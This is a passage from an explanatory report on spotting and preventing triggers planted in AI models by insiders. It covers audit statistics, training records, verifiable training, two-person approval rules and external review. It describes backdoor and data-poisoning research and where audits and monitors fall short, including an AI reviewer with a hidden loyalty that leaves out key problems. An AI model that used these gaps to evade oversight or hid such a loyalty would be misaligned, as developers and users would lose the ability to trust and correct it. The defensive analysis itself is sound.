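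In other cases, deeper access clearly helped. Examining the weights exposed the Game of Life trigger, and Taylor's blue team could use its best method only because it was able to train the models. In the Jane Street case, the participant also needed the original model for comparison. A developer normally has saved copies from earlier in training, but a customer who downloads a finished model may have nothing to compare it with.

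If someone planted a behaviour through training examples, those examples may show both the trigger and the response in readable text, so the examiner does not have to guess the trigger. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty that monitoring the training data could reveal. But the examiner needs the data the developer actually used. Hughes and colleagues assume their examiner lacks this data, partly because an attacker might have deleted the poisoned examples.

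### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if few models contain a trigger. Suppose a public website offers 10,000 models and ten of them have a planted trigger, a proportion invented for this example because nobody knows the real one. A scanner that finds 88% of triggers would catch about nine of the ten. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of clean models, it would flag about 100 of the other 9,990. Only about 8% of the 109 alarms would be real.

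In general, if p is the proportion of models with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, about 47% of the alarms would be real. At 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 clean models, about 90% would be real.

No published test comes close to establishing a false-alarm rate as low as one in 10,000. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

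False alarms are less of a problem if they are easy to check. Bullwinkel's scanner produces a candidate trigger, which an examiner can test on the model. A developer that releases a few models a year can also spend weeks investigating each alarm. But the investigation may be inconclusive. tushard found a repeatable effect that made a model's code less secure, and only the organisers' answer showed that it was not the planted one.

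Monitoring a model in use creates far more alarms, because the monitor has to check every conversation. At a million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms daily, and a probe with an AUROC of 99% could still have a higher rate than that. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny fraction of the alarms that its agents' work sets off.

### How much a clean audit is worth

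The more likely an audit is to find a real trigger, the more a clean result should reassure a developer. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a former employee planted a trigger. If a scanner that finds 88% of such triggers reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1.3%. If the audit would have found only 22%, as in the hardest group of models that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, the chance falls only to about 8%. If the audit cannot detect that kind of trigger at all, the chance stays at 10%.

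A second audit is more useful if it uses different methods, because an examiner who misses something once is likely to miss it again by repeating the same audit. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with either of two black-box tools.

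An audit that finds nothing is good evidence against crude tampering, such as a fixed phrase that sets off a fixed response in a small model, but weak evidence against a trigger that depends on context or was planted by someone who knew how the auditors worked. It can never prove that a model has no trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models no efficient examination could rule one out.

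Developers could make a clean result easier to interpret by testing the auditors, as Pistillo and colleagues proposed for code reviewers. The auditors would receive several copies of the model without knowing which ones had harmless planted behaviours. Finding nothing in the real model would mean much more if the auditors had also found, for example, nine of ten planted behaviours and reported none in the clean copies.

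## Could records of how a model was made reveal a planted trigger?

An auditor who finds no trigger in a finished model can turn to the records of how its developer made it. Good records can expose data or changes that the developer did not declare, but somebody still has to examine the declared data, because the records cannot show that it was harmless.

Records can support three separate claims. A signature shows that a file is the one the developer released. Lineage, a history of the data and code used to make the model, shows what was supposed to go into it. Verifiable training lets an outsider check that this data and code produced the model's weights.

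### Signed models

To sign a model, a developer calculates the file's hash, a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes. The developer then signs the hash with a private key, and customers check the signature with the matching public key.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend signatures as a defence against "model swap" attacks, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. They also want developers to check periodically that the model in use has the same hash as the approved version. Such checks are much harder during training, because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

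But suppose an engineer slips poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, and the company trains the model on them, tests it and signs it. The customer's signature check will succeed because the file, including the trigger, is exactly what the company released. Similarly, Juniper's customers would not have discovered the intruder's Q by confirming that a release came from Juniper.

### Lineage and tamper-evident logs

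For data from the internet, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source address, the time of collection, and every filter or change the developer applies afterwards. For text written by an AI model, they recommend recording which model wrote it, because of an effect called subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text has nothing to do with that trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model. A person reading the text would see nothing wrong, but a developer with a record of its origin would be alerted to the risk.

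An insider who can change the data may also be able to change the records. A tamper-evident log makes this hard to hide. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also rewrite all the later ones. The change will still be detectable if someone outside the insider's control has a copy of the latest hash. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage devices that cannot overwrite data once it is written.

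An engineer can still make a false entry or leave something out. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that sealing a record prevents later edits but does not make it truthful. Somebody has to repeat some of the work to find out whether the record is true.

### Repeating part of the training

Most proposals for verifiable training follow roughly the same steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, code, settings and random seeds by handing over their hashes. The developer can keep the contents private but cannot change them later without detection.
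2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume from that point, and records its hash.
3. After training, the developer seals the whole record with a final hash.
4. The auditor then chooses some segments of the training at random.
5. For each segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training with the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

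If the developer used undeclared data in a chosen segment, the results should differ. The auditor must choose the segments after the developer seals the record, because a developer who knew which segments would be checked could cheat in the others.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a check that needs less computing and that an auditor could apply to every segment. They found that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage gradually fades. An auditor can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent training on the data declared for that segment. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. In experiments on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method detected invented checkpoints and missing data.

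The method cannot test for data that the auditor does not know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of one segment's data, the test missed it. But the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and repeating that part of the training confirmed that something was wrong. A smaller addition might not move the weights noticeably, and Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted back doors. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, because nobody knows the training data in advance. This gap is serious because developers use reinforcement learning in post-training, where an insider has some of the best opportunities to tamper.

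### Why honest computers get different results

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again after rounding. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

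Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, split long sums into thousands of parts. Different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders, so their results differ slightly, and the differences grow as training continues. An auditor with a different type of GPU can therefore follow the record exactly and still get different weights. Accepting a near match makes cheating easier to hide, and researchers have forged records under an earlier scheme that allowed near matches.

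In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate with extra digits and round them off after each operation. Two GPUs then usually get the same number. Occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. This produced identical models on three types of GPU, and the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step. A dishonest trainer could choose some of the roundings, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives far too little control to plant a particular back door.

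The auditor repeats the entire training. If the final weights differ, the auditor and trainer compare hashes of their checkpoints from halfway through training, then from halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten comparisons find the segment where the two runs first differ. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only that segment.

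Another solution is to make every type of chip calculate in the same order. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues used RepOps at the company Gensyn to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software that lets anyone repeat any step on an ordinary computer and expect an exact match. Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. Training this way cost about five times as much as with standard software. Partly because of that cost, they used about a tenth as much data as the makers of a comparable model, and OPEN-1B did worse on standard tests.

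The simplest solution is for the auditor to use the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. Xia and colleagues did this for fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. They repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result matched exactly.

### How many steps an auditor must check

Suppose a training run has N steps, of which k are false, and an auditor picks s of them at random. The chance of picking at least one false step is

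1 − (number of ways to pick s of the N − k honest steps) / (number of ways to pick s of all N steps)

An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of picking a false one if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. If only one step is false, the auditor would have to check 180 to have a 90% chance of picking it. Starting from an earlier checkpoint improves the odds somewhat, because the auditor also repeats the steps in between.

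Random checks are much better at catching a developer who cheats throughout training than an insider who tampers with it briefly. This is a particular problem for planted triggers, because they may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a back door in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual changes in the weights or the error rate. When the fault was a setting that made some adjustments four times too large, this cut audit time by 49% or 67%, depending on how many steps were affected. When the fault was a skipped adjustment, which seldom stood out, the audit took 38% longer than one with only random checks. A well-hidden trigger might not stand out either, so an auditor should keep a good share of the checks random. Unlike a real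 auditor, Xia and colleagues also knew the faults when they decided how many checks to make.

The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeats 1% of the steps, chosen at random, while training continues. In Liu and Sharma's tests, it caught nearly all attempts to add or swap enough data to poison a model, but the altered data was spread evenly through training. A random 1% check has a 63% chance of including at least one false step if there are 100, but only a 1% chance if there is just one. The system also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy or alter this program, though a skilled insider would have a strong motive to try.

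| Work | Largest model tested (parameters) | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | Can miss small additions of data |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | Training takes 20–40% longer | The auditor repeats the whole run |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 times normal training | Full coverage needs many auditors |
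| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Training takes up to 19% longer | Relies on a program the trainer cannot forge |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | Training takes 13–50% longer on a 7-billion model | The auditor needs matching hardware |

The largest frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, far more than the models in any of these tests. Fine-tuning with a small add-on is a more realistic place to start.

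### Checking without seeing the secrets

An auditor who repeats the training needs the data and the weights, which most companies guard closely. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by showing cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites another that took less than a second for a network of the same size, but a frontier model is tens of thousands of times larger. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

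Some proofs require less computation but cover less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs that a finished model reaches a certain score on text chosen by an auditor. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed a proof of the second kind. It took 131 seconds for the operations they measured in a model with 13 billion parameters. Like any test of ordinary accuracy, this proof would not reveal a trigger.

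Another option is trusted hardware, in which a chip runs the training in a protected area and signs a statement of which program it ran. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that users must trust the chip's maker, that protection against skilled physical attacks is limited, and that current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models. Srivastava and colleagues add that an attacker who extracts the signing key from a single GPU can defeat the whole system. Physical attacks matter for insider threats because some employees can reach the machines.

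Auditors could also work inside a secure facility. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes running the checks on computers with no network connection, using random samples from records the developer committed to in advance. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a related approach, in which the parties can inspect one another's code.

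### Random seeds from a public source

The record should also show where the random seeds came from. If a trainer had used them to hide the kind of back door described in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem, an auditor who repeated the training with the same seeds would still get a perfect match.

Choi and colleagues calculate the seed by hashing the training data together with a 32-bit number the trainer chooses. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents a trainer from inventing a false history, for example by claiming training started from weights very close to the finished ones. But the trainer can still choose among 4.3 billion seeds, about as many tries as it takes on average to get a curve coefficient that starts with BADA55EC. Changing one comma in the data gives another 4.3 billion. This freedom is probably far too little to hide a secret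 across millions of random weights, but it is more than an honest trainer needs.

A public randomness beacon would remove nearly all of a developer's freedom to choose training seeds. A beacon regularly publishes fresh random numbers, which several operators produce jointly so that no single one can control them. The developer could commit to the data and code first, then take the seeds from the next number the beacon publishes. The design by Xia and colleagues uses a beacon called drand to choose which steps to audit, though their main prototype used random numbers generated on the auditor's side.

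A developer could still start several runs with different seeds and keep the one they liked best, so the log must include abandoned runs. An auditor must also be able to tell a second try from a repair, because legitimate interruptions are common. OPEN-1B lost nearly two of its 29.5 days to failures and other engineering problems. The auditor's computer also has to generate the same random numbers from the seed as the developer's did, which different chips do not do by default. RepOps solves this by calculating each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

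Above all, a public seed has no effect on poisoned data or malicious code.

### When the declared data is poisoned

The main objection to all these methods is that an accurate record of training on poisoned data still describes a poisoned model, just as a faithful copy of Dual EC still contained the back door. Xia and colleagues' guarantee does not cover harmful data that the trainer declared. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that their audit does not remove biases from a model.

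Somebody therefore has to examine the data, but there is far too much of it to read. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 250 poisoned documents in the research they cite would contain about 287,000 tokens. If 287 million tokens in the original data were poisoned, or 0.00029% of the total, a filter that caught 99.9% of them would still let 287,000 through. The model in this example is much larger than those in the research, so the exact numbers are uncertain. False alarms are also a problem, because a filter that wrongly removed 1% of the clean text would throw away a trillion tokens.

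Some poisoned data is hard to recognise even when an examiner inspects it directly. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In other research, a model acquired a back door although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data. An examiner who searches only for suspicious phrases will miss both kinds of poisoned data.

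To detect tampering with the filters, Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples and checking whether the filters still catch them. They also want separate teams to work on different filters so that no single insider understands them all, although this may make the filters worse. They recommend that more than one person approve any change to the data or the filters. They consider data auditing badly underdeveloped. They want the US government to fund research and to have security companies test frontier models by trying to poison them.

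Records alone are not enough, but they make a defender's work easier. Verifiable training lets an auditor check that the developer used only the declared data. It also forces an insider who poisons the data to leave the evidence in a sealed record, possibly next to their own name. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that most outside auditors can only query a model, so access to a trustworthy copy of the data would be a large improvement.

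Records become more useful once somebody has seen the model misbehave. Banerjee and Aarne think finding the data responsible for a known behaviour is easier than finding all poisoned data. Once that data is found, the log can show who added it and which other models were trained on it. The same data could also help a defender learn the trigger rule by Kaneko's method.

A developer with limited resources should probably check the post-training data first. It is much smaller than the pretraining data, an insider can tamper with it more precisely, and checking the fine-tuning takes less work than checking the whole training run.

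### What developers publish and keep

Donaghy and colleagues compare how much developers disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sell access to their leading models but do not publish the weights or full training history. The makers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM publish their weights and some of their methods, but not all their data. A customer can confirm that two copies of such a model are identical but cannot check what went into it. A few projects, such as OLMo and Apertus, also release their data and training instructions. Even then, someone who follows the instructions will get slightly different weights because of rounding. Donaghy and colleagues describe OPEN-1B as the first language model that outsiders can check step by step.

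Developers keep checkpoints that they don't publish. These would give an auditor a starting point, but repeating a segment of training exactly also requires the data order, the random seeds and the other settings from that moment. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to keep a snapshot of every step, but acknowledge that storage would be a major obstacle. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so saving 100,000 steps would require 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. Saving fewer checkpoints, along with a hash for every step, would need far less space, but an auditor would have to repeat longer segments.

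## Does it help to require several people for each change?

Records can help an investigator find out who tampered with a model. Multi-party control, a rule that no one can make a given change alone, is meant to prevent the tampering. It works well against one dishonest employee if the second person examines the change, but much less well against an executive who can waive the rule. Many of AI developers' published rules also protect a model's weights from theft, which is a different problem from alteration.

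### A secret that nobody ever holds

Cryptographers have a very strong form of multi-party control. Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, lets people prove that a payment is valid without revealing the amount or who paid whom. The proofs rely on a set of public numbers, and anyone who knew the secret behind those numbers could counterfeit coins. Zcash could not have generated them by hashing a piece of text, as Certicom proposed for Dual EC, because they must follow a hidden pattern that comes from a secret. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes how six people created the numbers together so that none of them ever had the whole secret.

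We can illustrate the idea with a small example. As in the earlier Dual EC example, we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The starting number, 2, is public.

1. Ana secretly chooses 3 and publishes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.
2. Ben secretly chooses 7 and publishes 8<sup>7</sup>, which leaves 89.
3. Chloe secretly chooses 9 and publishes 89<sup>9</sup>, which leaves 83.

The final public number is 83, and the trapdoor is 3 × 7 × 9 = 189, because 2<sup>189</sup> also leaves a remainder of 83. If Ana and Ben conspire, they know the factor 3 × 7 = 21 but still need Chloe's 9. With numbers of realistic size, they would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find it, so once Chloe destroys her number, no one can feasibly recover the trapdoor.

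Zcash's calculation was much longer, but it too was safe as long as at least one participant deleted their part of the secret. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless parts before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. They passed messages on write-once DVDs, which left a permanent record. One participant, the programmer Peter Todd, had been sceptical of the exercise. Another, who used the name John Dobbertin, turned out in 2022 to be Edward Snowden.

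The company acknowledged that it could not prove the six had not colluded and staged the event. Later ceremonies reduced this problem by admitting far more people. Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* removed the limit on the number of participants, and a 2023 ceremony for the cryptocurrency Ethereum collected more than 140,000 contributions. A sceptic who takes part in an open ceremony and destroys their own secret doesn't have to trust the other participants.

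But honest participants cannot correct a faulty design. In 2018 a cryptographer at the company found that the numbers published in 2016 included extra values, which anyone who understood the flaw could use to counterfeit coins without the toxic waste. The error was in the published procedure, so it made no difference whether the six had been honest. That October, Zcash switched to numbers from a new ceremony. Wong (2022) writes in *ZK FAQ* that ceremonies are "a pain to run" and must be run again after a mistake.

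### Why training is different

Felten suggested a public ceremony for choosing new Dual EC points, but no ceremony can make a whole model trustworthy. In the example above, every secret is a factor of the trapdoor, so the trapdoor stays hidden as long as one factor is unknown. Honest contributions to training don't give this protection, because a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a back door even when everyone else has contributed clean data.

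Suppose that each of n contributors has a chance p of being dishonest, independently of the others. The two chances of failure are then

- ceremony: pⁿ
- training: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, a figure invented for this example. A ceremony with six participants fails only if all six are dishonest, which happens about once in a trillion times. A training run with six contributors includes at least one dishonest person about 6% of the time, and one with 100 contributors about 63% of the time. Adding people therefore makes a ceremony safer but a training run riskier. Random seeds are an exception because several parties can generate them jointly.

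Requiring approval for each change restores part of the ceremony's advantage. A harmful change now needs a dishonest author and an approver who is either dishonest or fails to notice. If an honest approver misses a harmful change with probability m, the chance that one gets through is

p × (p + (1 − p)m)

If each person independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that a harmful change gets through is one in 100 without an approver. Requiring one approver lowers it to one in 10,000 if honest approvers catch every harmful change and about one in 900 if they miss a tenth, but only halves it, to about one in 200, if they miss half.

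### What an approver can see

How much an approver is likely to miss depends on what is changing. A system prompt is the easiest to review, because one person can read all of it. A second reader would probably have noticed the political instructions in Grok's prompt. But xAI already had a review process, and the employee got around it, so the software itself has to reject unapproved changes.

Code is harder to check because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven.

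An approver can usually read only a sample of the training data. If 250 of 50,000 new examples are poisoned and the approver reads 100 at random, the sample has about a 39% chance of including a poisoned one. Reading 600 raises this to about 95%, but the approver still has to recognise the example as harmful.

Nobody can judge a change to a model's weights by reading them, so an approver can only confirm that the file came from an approved training run and passed its tests. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release, that someone independently check that the released model matches the approved checkpoint, and that a log record who approved it, which tests they relied on and how the model should behave. This would stop an engineer who swapped in another model at the last moment, but not one who had poisoned the approved model months earlier.

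### Dividing the work

A developer can also separate the people who train a model from those who evaluate it, so that a dishonest trainer cannot choose easy tests or hide a bad result. Barings, a British bank, lacked a similar separation. Nick Leeson ran both its trading in Singapore and the office that recorded and settled the trades, which let him hide his trading losses. They reached £827 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. Separation would not stop a trainer who knows what the evaluators will test, or an executive in charge of both teams.

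Someone outside the training team can also review the training run by comparing its records with the approved plan. This can catch an engineer who departs from the plan, but not one whose poisoned data was already in it. Anthropic tried a related check, looking through a sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the published principles for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Previous goals* reported in October 2026 that the check had found nothing existing reviews were not already catching, so the company no longer runs it routinely. A later run of the check flagged nothing, which could mean that the data was clean or that the check could not recognise tampering. It looked only for conflicts that Claude could detect, and some poisoned examples look harmless even to a model that knows about the attack. Planting harmless test examples in the sample would help distinguish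 the two explanations.

Administrators need separate limits because they can grant access, including to themselves, and may be able to switch off the logs. Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access would give a reason and ask a colleague to approve temporary access. This would stop an administrator from acting alone and make a stolen account less useful. It would not stop an employee from tampering with the data or code during an approved session.

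Protected reporting channels help most against a plot led by an executive, where the other rules are weakest. Such a plot may need several people, and any of them could report it. The channels offer little protection against a lone insider whom nobody suspects. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of them an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The policy itself has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive.

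California has required the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel since January 2026. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices odd training data may have to rely on more general whistleblower protections.

### Theft and alteration

The best-known security standard for AI models is about theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 5, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes it, could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The study also lists 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's advice for immediate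 action includes letting fewer people access the weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks, according to RAND's newsletter.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that no comparable framework exists for alteration. They want NIST to write voluntary guidance and recommend that developers strengthen their insider-threat programmes.

Some defences against theft are useless against alteration. A thief may have to get terabytes of weights out of the building, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, which gives it time to notice a theft. Someone who plants a trigger doesn't need to take anything out. They could add a few hundred poisoned documents, which would fill only a megabyte or so.

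In May 2025 Anthropic described its two-party control in a report on its new security measures. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company had also begun to require extra reviews for some code changes. The 2023 post had recommended a broader measure, shared authorisation for every system used to develop, train and run advanced models.

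That same month, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats the standard had to protect against. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, the earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised standard therefore did not cover an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, which is one of the threats Banerjee and Aarne describe.

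The July 2026 policy is more ambitious. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to consider unauthorised changes to models, and the controls would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic's own plans are in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, whose goals it describes as public targets and not firm commitments.

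| Anthropic's measure | Against theft of weights | Against alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Second person approves access to weights | Yes | Only if someone edits or replaces the weights directly |
| Limits on outgoing data | Yes | No |
| Extra review of some code changes | Indirectly | Yes, for the code it covers |
| Checking that answers come from the approved weights (prototype, 2026) | No | Yes, if someone swaps the model after training |
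| Central records of development, searched by AI for suspicious behaviour (target: January 2027) | Yes | Yes, if the search recognises it |
| Strengthening internal systems against attacks on weights and training (target: July 2027) | Yes | Yes, but the public version gives few details |

Anthropic has published more on this subject than most developers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework also uses RAND's security levels mainly to prevent the theft of weights. xAI promised a review of prompt changes, which is meant to prevent alteration but covers only the part of the system that is easiest to inspect.

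### How two-person rules fail

One person who controls two accounts can get around a rule that requires two people to approve a change. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending payment orders over SWIFT, the international banking network. SWIFT warned its customers that attackers in such cases had obtained accounts with the power to create, approve and submit messages. An intruder at an AI company who controlled two employees' accounts could use one to approve changes made with the other. Requiring physical security keys makes this harder, but it doesn't stop two employees who collude, because each can use their own key.

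Approvers also come to rely on one another. The US Air Force requires several crews to check a weapon before it flies, but in August 2007 several skipped their checks, and a bomber carried six nuclear warheads across the country by mistake. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can reduce security, partly because each guard may assume that another will deal with a problem. A second approver at an AI company may likewise assume that the first read the code.

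Executives can declare an exception to the rule and so defeat it without deceiving anyone. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do. Under its 2026 policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is good enough. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on comparing the risk with that from other companies' models. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards. A company could make exceptions riskier for a dishonest executive by automatically reporting each one to the board.

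AI agents that review changes can make approval much faster, but they may share the faults of the model under review. Anthropic already used Claude to help review routine code changes in 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report went further and included a review of the report by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the review raised the concern that a company that knows how it will measure a model may end up training it to do well on those measures. But a model with a hidden loyalty could write an equally thoughtful review and leave out the most important problem.

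*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore suggests that defenders may need monitors from an independent source. Banerjee and Aarne similarly suggest that government agencies could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. An insider at one company would then have to corrupt a rival's model too. The protection is weaker against poisoned text on the public internet, because several companies may have trained on it.

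These cases show how two-person rules fail, but not how many crimes the rules prevented. No one is known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, for example, but the weapons also have guards and coded locks. The argument for the rule at AI companies rests mainly on reasoning about who could act alone, and on examples like Barings, where one person could.

### Speed and secrecy

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of these measures slow the work, which discourages companies from adopting them. Anthropic has built trial versions of its research systems under extreme security, partly to find out how much that security would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published a figure for the lost productivity.

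AI agents make it more obvious how much time human approval takes. If agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to read each one, reading them all takes 250 hours a day, or more than 30 full-time reviewers. A company could instead reserve careful human approval for the changes that give an insider the most power, such as those to post-training data, data filters, system prompts and released weights. But agents and insiders could still do harm through the code that people no longer read.

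Approval also conflicts with secrecy, because an approver who understands a change to the training method learns part of a valuable secret. RAND notes in a later report that such knowledge is harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Splitting the work so that each person sees only part of it protects the secret but makes each approver less able to recognise a harmful change. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this division also concentrates power in the few researchers who understand the whole system, and one of them could be the insider.

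## Could outside review of AI models fail as the review of Dual_EC_DRBG did?

An AI company's managers enforce its internal rules, so protection against a dishonest executive has to come largely from outside. Governments and private auditors already test leading models. As of December 2026, their work has several of the weaknesses that let Dual EC pass review, including secret records and heavy reliance on what the supplier tells them. Few reviewers are required to check whether somebody planted a hidden behaviour in a model.

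### Who reviews models and what they can see

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful AI models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen their defences. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the law and national security website Lawfare. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can attack computers.

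The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, and Frazier and a co-author call its section on testing "conspicuously hands-off". But the government has other ways to apply pressure. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back.

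NIST, which approved Dual EC, also houses the government's civilian AI testers at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main government contact for testing. The center has had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May.

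The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can meet the rules for the most powerful models. It generally requires evaluations by independent outsiders, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

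The UK AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Developers cooperate because they find its tests useful, according to thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had given the institute versions of their systems with safeguards removed and details of their safety filters. The companies did not mention giving it full training data.

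Private auditors get whatever access a developer agrees to. Most can only query the model, but some get more. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it also received the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions about training.

| Reviewer | Can it demand access? | Access known to the public | Main subject of its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
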